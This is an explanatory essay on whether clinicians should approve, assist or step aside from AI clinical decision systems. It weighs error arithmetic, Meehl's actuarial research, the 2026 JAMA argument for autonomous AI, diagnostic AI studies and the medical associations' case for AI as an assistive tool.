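# Keeping clinicians meaningfully involved when medical decisions are largely automated

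## Automated medical decisions and the choice between removing clinicians and assisting them

A clinical decision system is software that produces a diagnosis, a risk estimate, a test order, a treatment choice or a prescription for a particular patient. Simple versions have existed for decades, such as electronic records that warn physicians about dangerous drug interactions. Newer systems learn from large collections of images or text, and at some tasks they now make fewer mistakes than clinicians do. Physicians, regulators and developers disagree about what role this leaves for clinicians. Some want clinicians to step aside wherever the software is more accurate, arguing that people who can change its decisions will tend to make them worse. The large American medical associations want software to advise and clinicians to decide. Others reject this choice, arguing that clinicians and software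 can split the work in many ways.

### One prescription, five arrangements

A patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for some years is running out of tablets. Lisinopril can raise potassium and, in some patients, harm the kidneys, so someone should check a few numbers before renewing it. Under one clinic's *Medication Refill Standing Order* (2011), nurses and pharmacists checked potassium, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and blood pressure once a year. If a test was overdue, they could still issue a refill while the patient arranged it. If the patient seemed to have a side effect, or was using too many or too few tablets, the request went to the prescriber. Renewing the drug is a small decision, but it can be made wrongly. Software can take part in this decision in at least five ways.

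| Arrangement | What happens to the lisinopril request | The clinician's part |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The clinician handles the request and consults the system only if something looks odd | Makes every decision, sometimes with the system's view |
| Advice on every case | The system shows a recommendation, or the relevant results, beside each request | Makes every decision, always with the system's view |
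| Approval of the system's draft | The system writes the renewal, and nothing reaches the pharmacy until a clinician signs | Signs, changes or rejects each draft |
| System decides, with deferral of some cases | The system renews at once if the results are recent and normal, and passes on a high potassium or a new cough | Decides the cases passed on |
| System decides, with later audit | The system renews, and a clinician reviews a sample of renewals the following week | Can correct the next prescription or the system's rules, but not the renewal already sent |

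Advice on request and advice on every case are both adjunctive use, in which the system advises and a clinician makes every decision. Approval of a draft is also formally adjunctive, although the clinician starts from the system's answer. The last two rows involve autonomous use, in which the system's decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case first. Deferral means that the system, or a rule set in advance, passes a case to a clinician instead of the system deciding it.

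A clinician is "in the loop" if she approves each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if she monitors the system and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate this distinction in causal terms. The process can't produce a decision without the person in the loop, while a person on the loop can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. On their account, a clinician whose signature is mandatory is in the loop however routine signing has become, and one who has a short window to veto a decision is on the loop, even if the two roles feel much alike. A clinician who audits the system weekly is on the loop in a weaker sense, since she can change only its later decisions.

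Industry labels do not follow the distinction between removing clinicians and assisting them. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association (AMA) taxonomy for the codes that describe medical services in the United States, as revised in May 2026, defines three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation. At Level II, she can stop an action before it happens. Only Level III software starts treatment or testing by itself and continues unless someone intervenes.

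A clinician's place in the process also does not show how much she contributes. At two Mayo Clinic sites, requests for blood-pressure drugs used to arrive in clinicians' inboxes with no clinical data attached. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team added a panel in 2022 with green ticks and red crosses showing whether each patient's readings and laboratory tests were up to date. The panel used fixed rules, not AI. Clinicians handled 19,968 requests with it. Only 46% of the requests passed every check, but clinicians approved 90% of all requests. Even if they approved every request that passed, they must also have approved about four in five of those that failed. Blood-pressure control did not measurably improve relative to comparison clinics.

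Approving a request with a red cross can be right, as the 2011 protocol's stopgap refills suggest. But Matulis and colleagues suspect that full inboxes left clinicians little time to look. From here on, meaningful involvement means that the clinician has the information, time, skill and authority to change a decision for the better. The Mayo clinicians had the authority, and the panel gave them more of the information, but they probably lacked the time.

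### False alarms and missed cases

Anyone who says that a system "errs less" than a clinician has to specify which errors count. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask for a renewal and 50 of them should not get it without a change, say because their potassium is too high. A system flags 45 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 patients whose renewals are safe.

The 5 dangerous requests the system lets through are false negatives, and the 95 needless flags are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of real problems the system catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, here 855 out of 950, also 90%.

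Although both figures look respectable, only 45 of the 140 flags point to a real problem, so a clinician who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about two times in three. The general reason, according to a Knowable Magazine article on AI in radiology, is that when a disease is uncommon, most of the people tested do not have it, and any of them could get a false alarm.

The system in the example makes 100 errors, an error rate of 10%. A system that renewed everything without checking would make only 50, but it would miss every unsafe renewal. The concordance rate, the share of cases in which the system and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision, has the same problem, because the two will nearly always agree if both approve nearly everything. Any claim that a system is more accurate therefore depends on how the claimant weighs a missed danger against a needless delay.

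### The alleged dilemma

The argument for a forced choice starts from the premise that overriding a system means replacing its decision with another one.

1. For some kinds of decision, the system errs less than the clinician does.
2. A clinician who is free to override the system will spoil more of its right decisions than she repairs of its wrong ones.
3. So clinician and system together err more than the system alone.
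4. Either the clinician has this freedom or she does not.
5. So either clinicians leave these decisions to the system, or patients give up part of the reduction in errors.

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors defend a version of the first three steps.

Step 2 carries most of the weight, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the clinician puts right, and *h* the share of its right decisions that she turns into wrong ones. The error rate of the two together is then

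*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

and her veto does net harm whenever (1 − *e*)*h* is larger than *er*. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the clinician repairs half of those, which is 25. She cancels the whole gain if she spoils 25 of the 950 right ones, fewer than 3%. Now let the system improve until it gets only 10 wrong. She repairs 5, and spoiling 5 of the remaining 990, about half a percent, is enough to undo her work. The better the system, the less there is to repair and the more there is to spoil. This is why a veto that helps today may do harm in a few years, even if the clinician is no worse at her job.

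Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a clinician who is worse on average can still be right where the system is wrong. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which a tool finds 95% of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90%. He says the radiologist will find some of the 5% that the tool missed. If she finds three of every five, the pair reaches 98%, provided that she does not dismiss true nodules that the tool marked, though she may also add false alarms. The accuracy of the clinician and system working together is their joint performance, and we have to measure it to know whether it beats the system alone.

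There is evidence that assistance can bring large gains. *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?* (Muyskens, Ma and colleagues, 2024) discusses software from Singapore that grades narrowing of the lower spine on MRI scans. With its help, trainee and general radiologists raised their agreement score from 0.6 to 0.9 (where 1 is perfect), matching a specialist spine radiologist. This does not show that assisted radiologists outperform the software alone, which had also performed about as well as specialists.

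Three familiar problems lower joint performance, and each corresponds to a change in the formula. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have led to doubt, lowers *r*. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when the system is known to be more accurate, raises *h*. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability at a task that a system usually performs or assists with, probably makes both worse over time.

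Step 4 is also weak. It is true of any single decision, but the conclusion assumes that all decisions of a kind must either be handed to software or stay with clinicians. The 2011 refill protocol divided them by case. Nurses and pharmacists renewed lisinopril by rule, and requests with a warning sign went to the prescriber. A clinic could give software these routine renewals. Muyskens and colleagues instead divide the work by stage of care. They would let software read the spine scan without a radiologist, given comparable accuracy and a low risk from errors, while a surgeon still examines the patient and decides whether to operate. Dividing by case, however, avoids the dilemma only if someone can tell beforehand which cases the clinician would decide better.

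### Accuracy, authority and answering for harm

Much of the public debate fails to separate who decides more accurately, who should have the authority to decide, and who is accountable when a patient is harmed. The JAMA essay is mainly about accuracy. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop". He questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine, and didn't offer competing error rates. Both sides could be right, since they are addressing different questions.

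Claims about authority often rest on claims about accuracy. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend a pilot of AI prescription renewals. The board wrote that refills belong to licensed practitioners because each one requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the Mayo Clinic figures as a description of ordinary practice, though the board may well be right about what a refill should involve.

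Regulators have begun to treat software's authority as a matter of degree. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes to rate risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Neither measure includes average accuracy, so a very accurate system that acts alone where a mistake could kill would still rank as high-risk, and its maker might have to provide more evidence. The paper requests comment and is not binding.

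Responsibility for harm can be separate from both. Some Mayo Clinic physicians worried that a red cross on the refill panel made them responsible for fixing whatever was overdue, and the project team had to tell them that it did not. The red cross gave them more information without changing their authority. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes the opposite case, from a study of Danish hospitals. In some workflows, the software makes the operative decision and clinicians carry it out, yet the clinicians may be accountable for it. In the United States, provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. A hospital could also keep a physician's signature on every decision mainly to have someone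 to blame, which would establish who is responsible for harm without improving accuracy.

### Systems in use in late 2026

Most clinical decision systems on the market read images. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, and earlier that year about three-quarters of the total were for radiology. The radiology devices mark suspicious regions, measure structures or move urgent scans up the queue. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) covers the recent clearance of software that detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other chest abnormalities. The software is built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

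As of September, the FDA had authorised no generative device, so language models have come into medicine by other routes. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. Some tools do more than that. K Health's system takes a patient's history by chat in a virtual urgent care service, then suggests a diagnosis and treatment to the physician. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that in a study of simple complaints, the system's confidence was too low to recommend anything in 21% of cases, which is an example of deferral in practice. In Utah, where the state can waive its own rules for a trial, the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce has approved a second pilot, run by Legion, for psychiatric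 maintenance drugs.

These models do well on reasoning tests. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 article in Nature Medicine, gathers trials in which they matched or beat clinicians at selected diagnostic and treatment tasks, though its supplement notes that most of the trials used written or simulated cases. Software that runs a patient's care from end to end is rarer. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, found no system that managed an entire workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, with minimal oversight. Few systems being tested come close. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 8,532 registered studies and found that only 184, about 2%, involved AI that acts on a patient's data and adjusts as new data arrive.

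## The case for letting the system decide alone

The argument against letting clinicians correct software like this goes back at least to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a psychiatric patient would recover. Either a clinician weighed the facts and made a judgement, or a clerk entered the facts into a formula fitted to earlier cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and clinicians predicted more accurately in at most one.

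William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat clinicians in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians clearly won in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

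Meehl allowed clinicians to overrule a formula occasionally. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should disregard the prediction, because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula. Meehl thought an override made sense when the new fact was certain, its effect was obvious, and the formula didn't account for it. These conditions are met when a patient asking for more lisinopril mentions a pregnancy that isn't in her record, since the drug can harm a fetus, but not when a nurse feels that a patient "doesn't seem right for this drug."

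He was this strict because clinicians tend to see more broken-leg exceptions than there are. In a 1989 review in Science, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who could depart from a formula's answer generally did worse than if they had always followed it. They made some good exceptions but more bad ones.

Meehl's formulas used a handful of variables, whereas a language model can read the whole record, including a note about a pregnancy. That leaves fewer facts that only the clinician knows. But part of a formula's advantage was that it always gave the same answer to the same facts, and a language model may not.

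### The argument of the JAMA essay

The August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* applies similar reasoning to large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text. Emanuel wrote it with University of Pennsylvania research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, clinic executive Neal Khosla, and Neal's father, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla.

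They start from five "cognitive" tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They write that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at all five. They expect the gap to widen because the models are improving quickly, while deskilling may make physicians worse.

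They also argue that where AI alone is *consistently* better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician in or on the loop will probably make care worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Emanuel's explanation, quoted in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), is that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

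At 99.9% accuracy, the arithmetic supports him, because a physician with a veto would have almost no errors to correct. But the systems in the essay's main diagnostic studies are far less accurate. If a system gets 600 of 1,000 hard cases right and a physician corrects a quarter of its 400 errors, her veto does net harm only if she also overturns more than 100 of the 600 right answers, or one in six. She might overturn that many, but researchers would have to measure whether she does.

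Emanuel and his co-authors also compare medicine with chess. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their history of the game: the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best human-computer teams. A trauma surgeon writing for KevinMD (2025) made the comparison earlier, adding that Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, can't beat the strongest programs on his phone.

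For some years a strong chess player working with a program could beat the program alone, but that advantage later disappeared. The benefit of a physician's veto might disappear too. However, a chess player and a program have the same information about the position, while a physician can know a fact about a patient that the system lacks. The comparison therefore fits best where the system receives all the information the physician has.

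Axios quotes the essay's forecast that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for real-world cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

### The studies, and what the physicians had to do without

The evidence on taking a history comes mainly from a trial of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model system for talking with patients. Tao Tu and colleagues published the trial in Nature in 2025. In 159 scenarios, actors playing patients consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, against 50% for the primary care physicians. For asking about symptoms across the body the figures were 88% and 35%, and for family history 50% and 21%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler list these ratings in a reply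 to their critic Robert Wachter, which appears in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. AMIE also chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the physicians in 37%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

The physicians in this trial had only text chat, so they couldn't examine the patient, hear a cough or see a face. Most physicians also don't usually work by typing. Typing out questions about every organ system is slow for a person, but a language model can do it in seconds. This probably explains some of the gap in thoroughness, though it is less of an objection if the aim is to run a clinic by chat.

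For diagnosis, the essay relies on a test of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave it 377 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching puzzles, based on real patients whose illnesses were hard to identify. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%.

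The comparison with physicians comes from an earlier study in which 20 internists worked through 302 cases of the same kind. The JAMA essay gives their score as 15.9%, while Buckley and colleagues give 24% and say the physicians had unrestricted electronic search. The two figures probably describe the same physicians before and after they looked things up, in which case the essay used the lower score, from before the search. With the higher score, the model's lead is still large, at 36 percentage points instead of 44.

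A more serious limitation is that o3 received a finished account of each case, written by clinicians and including the relevant findings. When Buckley's team revealed the cases in stages, o3 had the right diagnosis anywhere on its list in only 27% of cases after the first stage. When the team gave o3 only the images and tables, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 19%. The team warns that careless use of these cases can overstate how well AI would perform in ordinary practice.

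For a later version of the paper, the team went beyond published puzzles and built a diagnostic system on a newer model, GPT-5.4. They gave it summary letters about patients whose own doctors had found no diagnosis that explained their illness. A national network for undiagnosed diseases had found the answer for 26 of these patients, and the system named the disease or the gene for 13 of them. No physicians attempted the same letters, but these patients had already been through extensive testing. Another Harvard group, which included one of the same researchers, compared OpenAI's older o1-preview with physicians. Fortune (2026) reports that the two attending physicians who judged the diagnoses favoured the model's, without knowing which diagnoses came from the model.

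The objection about finished cases applies less to Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, which has to ask for its information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases into an exercise that starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the system then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and gives only the information that each question or test would have produced. In the orchestrator, a single language model plays five roles, which include looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis and objecting to expensive tests.

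The team recruited 21 general physicians with a median of 12 years' experience and gave them 56 recent cases that the developers had kept aside. The physicians got 19.9% of cases right on average, and the best got 41%. The orchestrator got about 80% right across all 304 cases and did slightly better on the 56. Its tests cost an estimated $2,396 per case, 19% less than the physicians'. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers were on the internet. They also could not refer a patient to a specialist, as a general physician normally would with a case like this. Since none of the patients was healthy, Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives.

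Microsoft has since tested the effect of the ban on references. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports the results, published in Science in October 2026. The orchestrator scored 83%, general physicians without references scored 22%, and physicians with textbooks and the internet scored 36%. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the orchestrator scored 80% and physicians 47%. References helped the physicians considerably, but they still scored far below the orchestrator. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is now working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

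Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main example from real care is a study of 461 virtual visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. Software questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment, then a physician who could see that recommendation made their own. Reviewers rated the software's recommendations higher than the physicians'. However, the study included only visits in which the software was confident enough to make a recommendation, and it is unclear how often the physicians read it. The result supports letting a system decide alone when it is confident, but doesn't show who should handle the other cases.

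### Access, cost and the care patients get now

Another argument for autonomous use applies even if the system is no better than a good physician. If a clinician must approve every decision, the number of clinicians limits how many patients a service can treat. A physician who spends two minutes on each approval can handle only 30 patients an hour, however fast the software is. Running the orchestrator's model costs about 15 cents per case. Requiring a clinician for each case therefore removes much of the software's usefulness where clinicians are scarce.

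Without the system, a patient who can't see a physician this month faces a long wait or no care. Nori and colleagues suggest that accurate, inexpensive diagnosis could ease staff shortages, and they expect the greatest benefit in remote and poorly resourced places. By this argument, care from software alone could be worth having even if Wachter is right to call it medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues reject that label because they expect software-only care to become the best available.

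However, the orchestrator used about $2,400 of tests per patient, at American prices, to reach its diagnoses, and a district without physicians may not have a CT scanner either. The access argument is stronger for decisions such as renewing a lisinopril prescription, which needs a blood-pressure reading and a few cheap laboratory tests.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also object to treating physicians' decisions as the safe default. Their reply to Wachter cites estimates that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that specialists in ageing consider inappropriate for them. They liken keeping a physician in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. These numbers show that physicians make many mistakes,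 but not that a particular system would make fewer with the same patients. Emanuel told Southwick that "we don't know exactly how high" the misdiagnosis rate is, and he wants better data for that reason.

### Caveats, financial interests and Prasad's assessment

The essay includes substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulations. In a few recent studies, physicians matched or beat AI, for example in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and in cases with atypical features. Language models still behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. According to the essay, clinicians and AI work best together in radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline.

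The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel largely accepts the point about the evidence. He says few real-world studies exist partly because there are no settled rules on regulation, liability and payment for care that software gives alone. That explanation has some merit, since a hospital can hardly test what it can't legally or financially offer, but the evidence is still missing.

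According to Epocrates, the essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them had used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason, but the models in the studies the essay favours are now old too. This probably helps the essay's case, since the models that replaced o3 are considerably stronger, but it doesn't show how much better they would do with real patients.

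Two of the authors could profit directly if regulators and insurers accepted the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual clinic built around AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, which made several of the models in question. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings. These interests are a reason to check which studies the authors chose and which figures they quoted, such as the 15.9%, but they don't affect whether the orchestrator got its cases right.

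Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who often criticises conflicts of interest in medicine, is not very concerned about these conflicts. He points out that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would welcome a rebuttal beside each one by someone without conflicts. He thinks it is "absolutely possible" that AI will make some decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who override it will make outcomes worse. But he complains that both sides are arguing about a forecast. He would rather debate what a physician should do in clinic tomorrow, such as whether to extend a course of blood thinners.

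### Some tasks, or medicine as a whole

The essay's title is a question about "the best medical care", but its forecast covers only "some, maybe many" workflows. The title of a later opinion piece that Baker-Butler co-wrote with Emanuel (2026), *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, is narrower still. The broad and narrow claims are easy to confuse because the five tasks make up most of a routine consultation.

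A system that does each task well separately may still fail when it does them in sequence, because a mistake in the history carries through to the diagnosis and the prescription. In the test of o3, clinicians had already taken the history. The orchestrator had to ask for it, but a program with the full file answered in clean clinical language. AMIE talked to actors who knew their parts, whereas real patients forget things and their records contain errors. Wachter expects AI to learn to make sense of such cases eventually. He disagrees with the essay mainly about how much else physicians contribute.

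Much of medicine is also physical. Emanuel and his co-authors exclude surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy, which today's robots can't perform alone. Some critics overlook this. Whyte asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency room and "be treated by an LLM". Most people probably wouldn't, but treating chest pain can involve placing a stent or restarting a heart, which Emanuel's group doesn't propose leaving to software.

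Prasad extends the argument beyond the five tasks. He accepts that patients will always want human comfort, but he guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on long talks about the end of life, and he doubts that the comfort has to come from an oncologist. A nurse with a good bedside manner, visiting at home while software handles the treatment plan, might suit some patients better. Reorganising a whole specialty this way would need evidence about how patients fare over months of care. A clinic that wants software to renew lisinopril needs to show only that the software makes fewer harmful mistakes than its staff do on those requests.

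## The case for keeping the system as the clinician's aid

The large American medical associations would ask more of that clinic, because they want a physician to stay responsible for the decision even where the software makes fewer mistakes. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took this position in a 2024 policy paper. According to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024), the ACP wants AI to have only a supportive role in clinical decisions and prefers the term "augmented" intelligence. It also wants physicians to remain able to make good decisions if the software becomes unavailable.

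The AMA has spoken of "augmented intelligence" since its first policy on the subject in 2018, when board member Jesse Ehrenfeld recommended combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, both in patient care and in insurers' coverage decisions. A further policy, from November, holds that AI can't be licensed as a physician, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

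The framework that the AMA wrote in August with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit, is more flexible. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," according to the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It lists five responsibilities that should last: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and preparing the next generation of physicians. Physicians would help decide which work they keep and which could go to other staff, patients or technology. The framework doesn't assign any particular decision, and the AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* leaves the details to a later phase.

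In October the association published another framework, for "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* that the association wants such systems to earn authority by showing they deserve it. If software can earn authority, the AMA's objection to autonomous use is at least partly about the evidence so far.

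### What a list of tasks leaves out

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, conceded in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Medical Republic that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks", but added that medicine "is not a collection of tasks". He told Axios that it is "an art". He doesn't want physicians to avoid the software, and in November he told a health technology conference that they will have to use AI in their practice (Southwick, 2026, *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*).

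Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes the same point more precisely. In his book *A Giant Leap* he puts physicians aided by AI in the top tier of care. He agrees with the JAMA essay that AI will often diagnose and choose treatment better than physicians once someone has sorted out the relevant facts, and that doctors who intervene sometimes make things worse. He bases his objection on an analogy with hotel doormen. A hotel that thinks a doorman's job is opening the door replaces him with an automatic door, then discovers that he also hailed taxis, kept out intruders and recognised regular guests. Physicians may also do useful things that people will notice only after the physicians are gone.

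Clinicians may add value by working out which facts matter. Wachter points to an Oxford study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in which about 1,300 members of the public read a medical scenario and consulted a chatbot. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in about a third of cases, no better than people without them. Whyte seems to have had this study in mind when he said that most patients struggle to get the advice they need from a chatbot, as reported in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

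Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants weren't ill. They think a real sufferer would not make the mistake of one participant, who read about the worst headache of a person's life and typed in a "bad headache". The criticism is fair, though real patients play down symptoms too. The study also tested general chatbots, which mostly waited for people to volunteer information, so it is weaker evidence against systems like AMIE, which developers built to ask questions.

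Intuition is another candidate. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson recalls working as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. More than once, the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but something seemed wrong to her. She acted, and she believes the patients would have fared differently if she hadn't. Such rescues surely happen, but Ackerson describes only the times when her instinct was right. We would also need to count the false alarms to judge its value. Meehl's warning about broken-leg exceptions applies here.

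### The sufficiency argument

The argument has a clear quantitative form, though none of these people puts it in numbers. Clinicians aided by the system don't have to be as accurate as the system alone, as long as the accuracy given up is worth less than what patients would lose if clinicians stopped deciding.

Suppose that a clinician alone errs in 15% of cases, the system alone in 8%, and a clinician with the system's help in 10%. Among 1,000 patients, that means 150, 80 and 100 errors. Assistance captures 5 of the 7 available percentage points. Removing the clinician would prevent another 20 errors. Let *c* be the average harm from one of those errors, and let *B* be everything else that 1,000 patients gain from having a clinician decide, measured on the same scale. Removal is better only if

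20*c* > *B*.

So the value of the last 2 points depends on the decision. If the 20 errors are lisinopril renewals that arrive two days late, preventing them might not be worth taking the nurses off the job. If they are cases of dangerously high potassium that go unnoticed, *B* would have to be very large to justify keeping the nurses on it.

The 20 extra errors are also a net figure. The clinician might have corrected 30 of the system's 80 errors and wrongly changed 50 of its right decisions. If the 30 would have put patients in hospital and the 50 merely caused extra blood tests, the assisted clinician does less harm despite making more errors. The reverse is equally possible, and we can't tell which is true from a study that reports only error rates.

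Supporters of assistance also must not count the same benefit twice. A nurse who learns of a pregnancy missing from the record prevents a wrong renewal, and a good study of real patients would already include this in her error rate. A study using finished written cases would not, because its cases contain all the relevant facts. *B* should include only the benefits that the error rate leaves out.

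### How much assistance captures

The best evidence that assistance helps comes from colonoscopy. A physician examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles an adenoma. The physician then looks closer and decides whether to remove it.

Pu Wang and colleagues published an early randomised trial with 1,058 patients in 2019. Physicians found at least one adenoma in 29% of patients when they used the software and 20% when they didn't. In 2024 Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 trials with about 36,000 patients, in which physicians found adenomas in 45% of patients with the software and 37% without it.

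Michael Wallace and colleagues (2022) directly measured how many adenomas physicians missed. They examined 230 patients twice in a row, once with the software and once without, in random order. They counted an adenoma as missed if it turned up only in the second examination. Physicians missed 32% of adenomas when they started without the software and 16% when they started with it.

Physicians' judgement matters here because the software gives many false alarms. Cesare Hassan and colleagues counted about 27 per examination in 40 recordings. Most were caused by folds in the bowel wall, and physicians dismissed most of the alarms at a glance. But they didn't filter out everything. In a 2023 analysis of 21 trials by Hassan's group, physicians removed 0.52 harmless polyps per patient with the software, compared with 0.34 without it.

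Most of the additional adenomas were small. In the 44 trials, the number of advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, rose only from 0.15 to 0.16 per patient. Physicians usually knew whether the software was on, which may have affected how carefully they looked. Regular use may also make them worse at finding adenomas unaided. Still, the gain in detection is hard to doubt because so many trials agree.

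However, none of the trials tested the software alone, because it can't steer the colonoscope, so they can't show how much of the available gain clinicians achieve with AI assistance. The colonoscopy trials therefore support using AI as an aid, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which software could replace the clinician.

Radiology comes closer to such a task. Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that radiologists must not only mark an abnormality but also decide what it means given the patient's symptoms, history and earlier scans. Seth is an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has a commercial interest in radiologists keeping their jobs. But he also thinks it "highly likely" that autonomous reading will become viable, once developers have tested it in varied settings and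 it is clear who is responsible for errors.

Assistance has sometimes captured very little of the system's advantage on written diagnostic cases. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 74% with only their usual references and 76% with OpenAI's GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Assistance captured about 2 of the 18 points, compared with 5 of 7 in the example. The sufficiency argument would fail here unless the physicians added a great deal that the scores didn't measure.

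The argument can also hold for a task today and fail later. Suppose the system in the example improves until it errs in 2% of cases, and assisted clinicians improve to 7%. Their patients would be safer than before, but removing the clinician would now prevent 50 errors per 1,000 instead of 20, so *B* would have to be two and a half times as large to justify keeping her. The argument also doesn't apply where patients can't get a clinician at all.

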